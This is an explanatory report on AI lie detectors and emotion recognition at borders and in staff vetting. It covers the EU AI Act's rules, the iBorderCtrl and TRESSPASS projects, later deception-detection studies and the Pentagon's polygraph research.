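In June 2023 the European Parliament backed most of what the campaigners wanted, voting to ban emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. In the final negotiations with the member states' governments that December, it secured the ban only for workplaces and education.

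| | Emotion recognition at work and in education | Emotion recognition at borders | Polygraphs and similar tools at borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Mostly a duty to inform people | High-risk | High-risk |
| Parliament, 2023 | Ban | Ban | High-risk, if other law permits them |
| Final Act, 2024 | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons | High-risk, if other law permits it | High-risk, if other law permits them |

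Even Parliament's version might not have banned iBorderCtrl. It kept polygraphs and similar tools on the high-risk list, and ADDS's developers had always maintained that their system did not read emotions.

### Does a lie detector recognise emotions?

The answer depends partly on the word "intentions" in Article 3, which defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. The same article defines biometric data as personal data resulting from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, according to the consolidated text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The eye and head movements that ADDS extracts from video seem to fit this definition.

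Deceiving someone means intending to create a false belief, so software that labels an answer deceptive infers an intention. On this reading, ADDS is an emotion recognition system even though it doesn't link movements to emotions.

The European Commission leans the other way in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). The guidelines distinguish polygraphs, which infer deception, from emotion recognition systems, which infer states such as sadness or anger. A lie detector can belong to both categories, for instance if it treats fear as a sign of lying. But the guidelines also call for a broad reading of "emotions or intentions", which makes the distinction hard to apply to ADDS.

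The classification affects who checks the system. The developer of a lie detector for borders may normally assess for itself whether the product meets the Act's requirements. If the product also counts as emotion recognition, it needs a third-party assessment according to the guidelines, although the Act lets a developer avoid this by fully applying approved technical standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment that postponed the duties, lists the kinds of system that outside assessors can apply to check, with a code for emotion recognition but none for polygraphs.

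Developers therefore have a reason to insist that their systems do not read emotions. Under the draft guidelines, O'Shea's argument that ADDS needs no psychological theory could help a company avoid an independent assessment.

### What the Act bans

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A border agency therefore may not use emotion recognition to judge the mood of its own guards, although the Act leaves open its use on travellers. The ban could also prevent one use that AVATAR's developers had proposed, screening applicants for border officer jobs, if the kiosk infers emotions.

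*Recital 44* explains the ban. Recitals introduce an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they impose no duties of their own. This one expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings, and warns of discrimination. It concludes that a ban is appropriate at work and in education, given the imbalance of power there.

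Both parts of this reasoning apply at a border. A traveller's face is no easier to read than an employee's, and an officer who can refuse entry has at least as much power as an employer. The European Commission, on its help site for the Act, describes people in migration and border procedures as often particularly vulnerable and dependent on the authorities' decisions. The recital gives no reason for treating travellers differently from employees.

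Other bans could apply to some border lie detectors. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that predicts "criminal intent" from a traveller's gaze or speech, which may fall under the ban on predicting crimes solely from profiling or personality traits. A system that ranks migrants' general trustworthiness over time may amount to banned social scoring. But a tool that only assesses whether answers are truthful is not banned merely because it misclassifies stress or a cultural habit as deception. A company that sells a kiosk as a way to recognise potential terrorists would therefore take a greater legal risk than one that sells the same kiosk as a lie detector.

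### What it means to be high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 7(a) covers polygraphs and similar tools used by or for authorities responsible for migration, asylum and border control. The European Commission gives two examples. In one, software analyses a traveller's words and behaviour during a second inspection at an airport and gives the officer a "supplementary credibility indicator". In the other, a consulate analyses the voices of visa applicants. A program that only transcribes or translates the interview is not covered.

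iBorderCtrl would be high-risk even though a guard has the final say and other risk information is used. According to the European Commission's guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a lie detector is high-risk, because officers may rely too heavily on its output. The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but under the guidelines a tool that judges credibility cannot qualify. Connected modules also count as one system, so ADDS's first step, which locates the face and eyes in a video, might be exempt by itself but not as part of a system that produces a deception score.

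High-risk status does not make a lie detector lawful. Annex III covers these tools only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law, and the guidelines repeat this condition for border control. The iBorderCtrl partners knew they would need a legal basis, and the AI Act did not supply one, so a government that wanted to use ADDS would still need a law that authorises the interview and limits what officers may do with the result.

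### What iBorderCtrl would have to prove and disclose

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it. For a commercial version of iBorderCtrl, the provider would probably be a company from the consortium and the deployer a border police force.

| Duty | Who | What it would involve for iBorderCtrl |
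|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Identify risks to travellers' rights and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| Data (Article 10) | Provider | Use recordings that suit the purpose and represent the travellers and the border setting, and look for bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | Record design choices, test results, limitations and accuracy for particular groups |
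| Logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Both | Build in automatic records of the system's operation and keep them for at least six months |
| Accuracy and instructions (Articles 13 and 15) | Provider | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and tell the border police what it is |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Both | Let trained guards interpret, ignore or override a score, and warn them about relying on it too much |
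| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Border police | Before first use, describe who may suffer harm and what happens if things go wrong, and notify the supervisory authority |
| Information and explanation (Articles 26 and 86) | Border police | Tell travellers about the system and, after a decision that seriously affects them, explain its role |

These duties address several faults of the original project. The Hungarian officer who saw the reporter's score of 48 would have had instructions stating how accurate such scores were. The provider would have had to record error rates for women and ethnic minorities where relevant. It also could not easily have presented 32 volunteers in a laboratory as representative of travellers at the Serbian border.

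The public would see much less than the supervisors. Providers and public authorities must register most high-risk systems in a public EU database, but systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. These entries also omit the description of the system's data and operating logic and the summary of the impact assessment. Someone in Breyer's position could not look up the error rates and would again have to request documents and argue about commercial secrets.

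Border authorities also benefit from other exceptions. If they develop a system themselves, its technical documentation stays on their premises, where supervisors can inspect it. For exceptional reasons of public security, a supervisory authority may allow a system into use before its assessment is finished. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

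The national data protection authority, or another body with similar independence, will usually supervise these systems. If an immigration authority is going to use a border lie detector that needs an outside assessment, the supervisor does it instead of a private company. This removes one commercial conflict of interest, though a data protection authority may have little experience in judging experiments on deception.

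### Laboratory research and border pilots

The Act largely exempts research. Article 2 excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. But in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the second exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The suitcase experiment in Manchester would be exempt today, but a pilot with travellers at a Hungarian crossing probably would not, especially since the project's eventual goal, according to its own documents, was a marketable product.

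Article 60 of the Act sets conditions for such a pilot. The provider must get its plan approved by the supervisory authority, register the test, and normally finish within six months, which can be extended once by another six. Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions. In law enforcement, testers may proceed without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test does not harm the participants and the testers delete the participants' data afterwards.

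Under these rules, the dispute over who took part in the iBorderCtrl pilots would have mattered legally. If only project staff played travellers in a simulation, Article 60 might not have covered the pilots. If outsiders took part, as The Intercept's reporter did, the partners would have needed an approved plan describing the participants and methods. Supervisors would then have had a record of the facts that the Commission and the journalists later disagreed about. The entry for a border test would be in the closed section of the database.

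### The 2026 postponement

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for lie detectors and the other uses in Annex III.

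The 2026 amendment left the definition of emotion recognition and the entry on polygraphs unchanged. It added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent and on systems that create child sexual abuse material, but did not ban lie detectors.

The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of providers and deployers. Article 50 still applies from 2 August 2026. It requires deployers of emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, but exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. The rules on registration and real-world testing are also outside the postponed sections, but they refer to high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027. It is therefore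 doubtful whether a supervisor could enforce these rules against a border lie detector before then.

Systems already in use get more time. If an authority lawfully starts using a high-risk system before 2 December 2027, the duties generally apply only after a significant change in its design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. According to the recitals, this grace period covers a whole type and model. If a border force with the necessary legal basis installed one interview kiosk in November 2027, it could add identical kiosks in 2028 and 2029 and run them all until August 2030 without assessing them under the Act. ADDS's developers planned to retrain their network and adjust its thresholds, and it is unclear whether such changes would be significant enough to end the grace period early.

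The version of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* discussed here is also a draft, with a consultation open until 23 July 2026. Even final guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge could still decide that every lie detector that reads faces infers intentions.

### A ban or regulated use

Supporters of a ban argue that paperwork cannot make an ineffective method work. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) calls the narrow ban a "dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle". Under that principle, authorities should hold back a risky technology while its safety is in doubt. Legislators recorded their doubts about the science in recital 44 but still permitted most uses. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* raises the same concern, using iBorderCtrl as its example.

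The case for regulated use is that legal duties can control the risks while keeping useful technology available. The European Commission describes the high-risk rules as a way to make systems perform accurately, protect fundamental rights and encourage the use of trustworthy AI. A supporter could also argue that a broadly worded ban could cover future systems that might work much better, such as one that compares a traveller's story with verifiable facts instead of watching blinks.

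This is a good reason to word a ban carefully, but a weaker reason not to have one. The Commission must regularly review the list of bans, and legislators could lift a ban on facial lie detectors if convincing evidence emerged that they work. Border authorities would lose little in the meantime, because none is known to rely on such a system for real decisions. Regulating these systems would be better than banning them if the high-risk duties kept invalid ones off the market.

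The AI Act requires lie detectors used at borders to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and the provider chooses the measures and thresholds for its own tests. The provider could report how well the system identifies volunteers who lie on instruction, because those are the only people whose honesty it knows. The Act does not explicitly require a trial on real travellers with independent evidence of who lied, or an estimate of how many flagged travellers would be honest. A strict assessor could demand both, arguing that the data must suit the setting where authorities will use the system. A provider that assesses itself might conclude that a larger laboratory study is enough.

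The amendment does make it easier for a developer to test whether its system wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another. Article 4a allows providers, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when they need it to detect and correct bias. Unlike journalists, equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the supervisor, which gives them a way to reach the results.

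### What other law already requires

Border authorities must consider travellers' rights before December 2027, because data protection law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights already apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers ordinary immigration checks, and the Law Enforcement Directive covers the prevention and investigation of crime. Both require a legal basis, a specified purpose and a risk assessment before an authority begins high-risk processing. Under the GDPR, consent is also doubtful when a public authority asks for it, since the person may not feel free to refuse. That is a problem for any routine system that relies on volunteers, as the iBorderCtrl pilots did.

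Like the directive, the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and having a guard approve each result may not avoid the restriction. In a December 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. By analogy, a traveller could argue that the software had made the decision if guards almost always sent people with high deception scores for further checks and those checks significantly affected them.

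Under the Charter, a measure that interferes with privacy must be necessary and proportionate. In June 2022, the Court of Justice applied this test to the automated screening of air passengers' booking data. It noted that, on human review, at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. It still allowed the screening, subject to strict limits and individual human review, but ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human control. It also warned that AI could be too opaque for anyone to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy. By this reasoning, a high rate of false flags would not be enough to make a border lie detector unlawful, but the detector would be difficult to defend if nobody could explain its scores.

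A ruling in a Hungarian asylum case comes closest to a legal requirement that lie detectors be scientifically valid. The Hungarian authorities had rejected the claim of a Nigerian man who said he was gay, after a psychologist gave him personality tests, including one that required him to draw a person in the rain. In January 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that officials could not use such tests to establish his sexual orientation. It held that an expert report is acceptable only if its methods are sufficiently reliable by the standards of the international scientific community, and that an asylum seeker's consent to a test is not necessarily free. The judgment does not mention lie detectors or ordinary border checks, but an asylum seeker whose claim failed because of an ADDS score could rely on it directly, and the authority would then have to defend the science in court, regardless of the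 AI Act.

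## Lie detection research and purchasing after iBorderCtrl, 2019 to 2026

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any border authority regularly uses an AI lie detector on travellers. After the iBorderCtrl pilots, Silent Talker's developers looked for private customers, the EU finished a second screening project, and researchers tested detectors on volunteers and job applicants. In 2026 the Pentagon asked for money to build a polygraph with AI scoring to vet staff, not travellers.

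Some press reports suggested that AI lie detectors would soon be used at borders. In 2024, Biometric Update's *Travelers to EU may be subjected to AI lie detector* repeated a Mail on Sunday story that iBorderCtrl or similar software could become part of the EU's new entry and travel authorisation systems. The article cited no decision or contract to add a lie detector to either system.

### Silent Talker as a business

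Silent Talker launched as a business in January 2019, while its technology was still part of the border pilots, according to MIT Technology Review. Companies House's *Company Overview for SILENT TALKER LIMITED (04204142)* lists an earlier, non-trading company of the same name, which was formed in 2001 and dissolved in 2013. Its registered office was at Manchester Metropolitan University's legal department.

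The new company had one room in an office park about a mile from the university. Its software ran on an ordinary laptop, sent encrypted data to a server and returned a graph of the probability of deception over time. Customers paid about $10 per minute of video. O'Shea showed a reporter a recording of a man answering questions about a $50 theft. A needle swung towards red when the man gave false answers, but the company had chosen the recording, so the demonstration did not test the software's accuracy.

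Bandar said the company was in talks with law firms, banks and insurers, which might use the software in job interviews and fraud checks. MIT Technology Review named no buyer, and neither did Biometric Update four years later, when it described the software as on sale. Private firms were in some ways easier customers than governments, because politicians who support a lie detector have to answer to voters, and American courts could exclude its results as they usually exclude polygraph results.

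When the magazine asked about the small published samples, a company spokesperson replied that its experiments had included hundreds of people in total, but that some were commercial and confidential. Pooling small experiments can give a better estimate of accuracy, but only if the developers release the results of all of them, including any that went badly.

Private firms can find out later whether some of a detector's warnings were right. Neuro-ID, a company in Montana, scores online applicants from 1 to 100 by how they type and move the mouse. In a case study of 20,000 applications to a shopping website, fewer than half of the applicants with the lowest scores turned out to be fraudulent. Of those who scored between 20 and 30, only 10 percent were a fraud risk. A low score is therefore not proof of fraud. The company could calculate these rates because fraud eventually shows up in the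 accounts. Border agencies can't make the same check on a visitor who lies about a trip and goes home, because the lie leaves no such record.

### TRESSPASS, 2018 to 2021

The EU's next project, TRESSPASS, overlapped with iBorderCtrl. Demokritos, a Greek research centre, led it from June 2018 to November 2021. AlgorithmWatch's *TRESSPASS* puts the EU's contribution at about €7.9 million, three-quarters more than iBorderCtrl received, and describes a system that analyses travellers' web content and facial micro-expressions.

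The 22 partners in TRESSPASS wanted border guards to check travellers based on their estimated risk, at airports and ports as well as land crossings. In a project leaflet, TRESSPASS (2019) announced a pilot at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport for October 2020 that would combine information received before the journey with travellers' behaviour at the airport. Behaviour was one input among several, as the ADDS score had been in iBorderCtrl.

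CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* states that TRESSPASS built on "results and concepts" from iBorderCtrl and from two airport security projects. This links the projects but doesn't establish that TRESSPASS used ADDS. Biometric Update wrote that the TRESSPASS consortium had piloted iBorderCtrl's software, but it seems to have confused the two projects, since iBorderCtrl's own partners ran its pilots.

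The TRESSPASS pilots used volunteers, and the project's *D9.5 Periodic ethical report 3* includes the consent forms and the information they received. TRESSPASS also left a fuller public record than iBorderCtrl, including a 119-page evaluation of the pilots, *D8.5 Lessons Learnt from Pilots*. But if no real traveller received a risk score, as TNO says, the pilots could not measure how often such a score would be wrong.

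### Two later experiments

The 2018 suitcase study had few volunteers, and they had nothing to gain by lying well. Two later experiments each dealt with one of these weaknesses. In *Deception in the eyes of deceiver*, Khan, Crockett and colleagues (2021) applied the Silent Talker software to a larger group. The team, which included O'Shea, came from universities in Liverpool, Manchester and Los Angeles. In *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, Suen, Hung and colleagues (2026) recorded real applicants at a company in Taiwan.

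| | Avatar interviews, 2021 | Job interviews, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 volunteers | 121 applicants, and 30 more for a second test |
| Questions | 12, from an on-screen border guard | 5, as text on a phone |
| How the researchers established the truth | They assigned half of the volunteers a deceptive role | Applicants rated their own honesty afterwards |
| Headline result | 78% of one-second slots correct | 91% and 84% of variation explained |
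| New people in that test? | Yes | The paper does not describe a split by person |
| Result on new people | 78% of slots correct | 28% to 52% of variation explained |
| Likeness to a border | Similar questions, but no real stakes | Real stakes, but no officer and no border |

#### A hundred volunteers and an avatar

Khan and colleagues asked 50 volunteers to answer truthfully about a trip they were planning and gave each of the other 50 one of four short fake profiles. A hidden operator controlled the avatar, as in 2018. The software turned 1,200 recorded answers into about 255,000 one-second vectors. The researchers trained their programs on 80 people and tested them on the other 20, and did this ten times with different selections.

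The best program was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It caught 72 percent of the deceptive slots and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the truthful ones. A neural network, the type of program inside ADDS, was right 72 percent of the time. ADDS had scored about 75 percent on people outside its training group of only 30, and its developers had expected a larger and more varied group to improve it. The newer figure shows no such improvement, though the two may not be exactly comparable because the earlier one probably refers to whole answers.

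The new data removed the suspicion that a program could do well just by flagging women. That was possible in 2018, when most of the women were lying. This time 22 of the 50 deceptive volunteers and 18 of the 50 truthful ones were women, so flagging every woman would have been right for only 54 of the 100. The other suspicion remains, because again only the deceptive volunteers had a false identity to remember.

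Khan and colleagues reported error rates per second of video, not per person. If the same rates held per person and one traveller in 20 were lying, about 19 percent of the travellers flagged would be lying, compared with 14 percent at the 2018 rates.

The researchers looked for a better cut-off in one of the ten runs. When the software called a slot deceptive at any probability above 35 percent, it missed 20 percent of deceptive slots and wrongly flagged 20 percent of truthful ones. They suggested that this cut-off might be useful in general, but they had picked it after seeing the results for those 20 people. The same run also had a puzzling result at a cut-off of 5 percent, where the software caught 99 percent of deceptive slots and wrongly flagged 22 percent of truthful ones, far better than the study's main result. Both cut-offs would need testing on other volunteers before anyone relied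 on them.

The paper mainly concluded that eye movements matter more than other facial movements, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers ranked the 36 measurements using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. This technique does not use information about who is lying, so an eye measurement can rank highly just because people's eyes move a lot. The researchers then showed that the 24 top-ranked measurements worked as well as all 36. But the software had only 16 eye measurements, so at least eight of the 24 described something else, and the comparison did not test the eyes alone.

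Khan and colleagues described some of these observations from the data as pointers for future work, not scientific conclusions. The iBorderCtrl grant partly funded the study, and they thanked Silent Talker Ltd for help with the experimental design. They declared no competing financial interests, although O'Shea's biography in the paper describes him as a co-founder of the Silent Talker team.

How much ADDS counted in iBorderCtrl's risk score is disputed. The paper states that immature tools had little influence on the overall risk assessment and that the system left out results based on poor data. This supports the project's claim that it did not rely on the interview alone, but it also means that the pilots could have produced a sensible overall risk score even if the lie detector did not work.

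#### Job applicants in Taiwan

The applicants in the 2026 study wanted a job, so they had a real reason to exaggerate. After they recorded their answers on an interview platform, the researchers invited them to fill in a questionnaire that the employer would not see. It asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they had honestly promoted themselves, honestly defended themselves, made things up and hidden information. The researchers then tested whether software could predict these ratings from the applicants' facial expressions and head movements.

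The figures of 91 and 84 percent, for honest and deceptive behaviour respectively, are easy to misread. They don't mean that the software was right 91 percent of the time. They give the share of the differences between applicants' ratings that its predictions account for, which is the square of the correlation between the two:

share of variation explained = r²

A correlation (r) of 1 would mean that predictions and ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

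The high figures are probably due largely to how the researchers divided the recordings. They cut each 15-minute interview into 11 five-minute clips starting one minute apart, so neighbouring clips share four minutes of footage. They then randomly assigned 80 percent of the 1,331 clips to training. If they did so without regard to the person, a test clip from the middle of an interview had about a 96 percent chance of having at least one of its two nearest neighbours in the training data. The software would then have trained on most of the same footage, labelled with the correct answer. The first ADDS test had the same problem.

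The fairer test used 30 applicants whose videos were not in the training data. Correlations fell from 0.89–0.96 to 0.53–0.72, so the software explained 28 to 52 percent of the variation. With 30 people, a correlation of 0.53 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.75. This is much weaker than the headline result, but it is still better than chance and deserves an attempt at replication.

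Suen and colleagues compared the software with 30 human resources professionals, each of whom rated three of these applicants. The interviewers' ratings correlated with the applicants' own at between −0.26 and 0.15, and the interviewers hardly agreed with one another. The software did much better, but it had been trained on the faces and questionnaire answers of 121 other people, and the interviewers had received no such training.

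The software may have recognised a type of person rather than lying. The questionnaire gave each applicant one set of ratings for the whole interview, so the study cannot show whether the software can recognise a particular false answer. The researchers also found that applicants admitted to more invention if another program that reads facial expressions had scored them higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety. Anxious-looking applicants might be more willing to confess to exaggerating. At a border, software that had learned this association would flag anxious people whether or not they were lying.

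The researchers chose self-ratings because only the applicants knew how honest they had been. This is reasonable, though people may not admit everything. The researchers warned that the results might not apply in other cultures and recommended using the predictions only to choose follow-up questions.

Neither study tested its program on recordings from a different setting, where other detectors have usually done badly.

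### EyeDetect and the Texas border

The closest thing to a border trial since iBorderCtrl came from an American programme for vetting staff. EyeDetect, made by the Utah company Converus, uses infrared cameras to measure a person's pupils and eye movements while they answer questions on a screen. The theory is that the mental effort of lying widens the pupils. Two American police forces, one in Salt Lake City and the other in Columbus, Georgia, have tested would-be recruits with EyeDetect.

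Converus pointed MIT Technology Review to studies with up to 150 people in which EyeDetect was about 85 percent accurate. Charles Honts, a psychologist on the company's advisory board, said he did not use EyeDetect because the data were limited and came mostly from one laboratory. He was more critical of the facial movement analysis used by AVATAR and Silent Talker, for which he saw "almost no support". Converus competes with both, but Honts's reluctance to use its product makes him more credible.

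The Intercept (2023) quoted a critic who said that a measured emotion could mean either that a person was lying or that they were honest and afraid of not being believed. The company replied that critics had misunderstood correlation, since nobody could tell liars from truthful people without some link between bodily changes and deception. The company is right that such a link is necessary, but it assumes that the test can tell the two groups apart.

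The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for US security clearances, has studied EyeDetect for several years. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* describes the work using budget documents. By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency was testing the system on staff in specialised training, with mixed results. The programme then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a new decision algorithm, and Congress added $3 million in fiscal year 2023.

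The next year the programme moved to field trials involving the University of Maryland and Texas A&M University. According to the budget papers, researchers would investigate EyeDetect "with issues relevant to the Texas-Mexico border" and with a different population from the earlier studies. Insiders told Biometric Update that the purpose was to see how the method performed with other kinds of people and under other kinds of stress. Nothing in the account suggests that officers used scores to decide whom to admit. The 2026 budget still mentioned collecting EyeDetect data in the field but listed no new money for it.

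JASON, a group of government advisers that had criticised studies of behaviour detection at airports, had already reviewed ways of sensing the body from a distance, including eye tracking, radar, thermal cameras and lasers that measure the heartbeat. It found most of them unproven for detecting deception and none of them mature, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2021).

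### The Pentagon's request for a new polygraph

DCSA's 2027 budget request includes $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. The agency wants $6.42 million in the first year and between $5.65 million and $6.45 million in each of the following four (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*). Congress had not approved the request when the plan became public in September 2026.

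The programme's two main technical parts are "standoff sensing", which takes physical readings without attaching anything to the person, and machine-learning software that scores the readings and helps the examiner reach a decision. The agency would use the results to vet staff, not travellers, and to look for "insider threats", meaning employees who might leak secrets or do other harm.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had chosen two companies in 2023 to build prototypes of the sensors. One, Presage Technologies, says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras. The other, Altec Research, has a device that tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. Potomac Officers Club reported that universities would evaluate the prototypes, partly on whether they met the defence department's ethical principles for AI.

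It makes some sense to score polygraph charts with software, because two examiners can read the same chart differently, and an examiner who already suspects someone may see what they expect. Software would score identical charts identically, but it would not change what the charts measure. To avoid the many false alarms that the National Research Council predicted for staff screening, developers would need to train a scoring program on examples of real spies under questioning, and few exist. Laboratory volunteers could supply more examples, but these would raise the same doubts as the suitcase experiments.

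The experts whom MIT Technology Review consulted were sceptical, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Kyri Kotsoglou of Northumbria Law School called the project a misguided attempt to reduce something complex to something tangible. Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University in Rotterdam said that people who know how such a test works can beat it. Her objection matters more for trained spies than for ordinary employees, who would make up nearly everyone tested.

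Marion Oswald, a professor of law, feared that the Pentagon would use the new methods more as a psychological prop than as a scientific tool. The Pentagon was investigating press leaks at the time and had reportedly polygraphed about 50 officers on the Joint Staff. A prop can work because people who believe in a lie detector may confess. JASON made the same point about voice stress analysis, joking that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be far cheaper. But if the benefit comes from fear of the machine, the agency doesn't need its scores, and anyone it disciplines because of a score has good reason to complain.

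#### What the agency says it has left out

*Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) describes declassified slides and earlier official statements indicating that by July 2026 the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to judge trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Defense News asked the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) about criticism of these plans and published the agency's 30 September email reply on 5 October. DCSA said that "active research and development" under its "Modernizing Polygraph" effort did not include facial action coding, micro-expression analysis or vocal analysis. It also ruled out generative AI and large language models.

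According to DCSA's reply, its current polygraph research does not include the methods that critics attacked most strongly in iBorderCtrl. The agency did not say it had excluded them because they failed its tests, and said it would keep monitoring them in case they became useful. It is unclear whether the agency changed its plans or had kept its polygraph research separate from these methods all along.

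The exclusions also leave room for AI that scores pulse, breathing or skin temperature, so a camera could still film an employee's face as long as the software did not classify expressions. The agency did not address another group of models on the slides, which search spoken and written language for patterns of "deceptive speech". Its reply covers only its own research. US border officers work for a different department, which could still buy a system that analyzes faces or voices.
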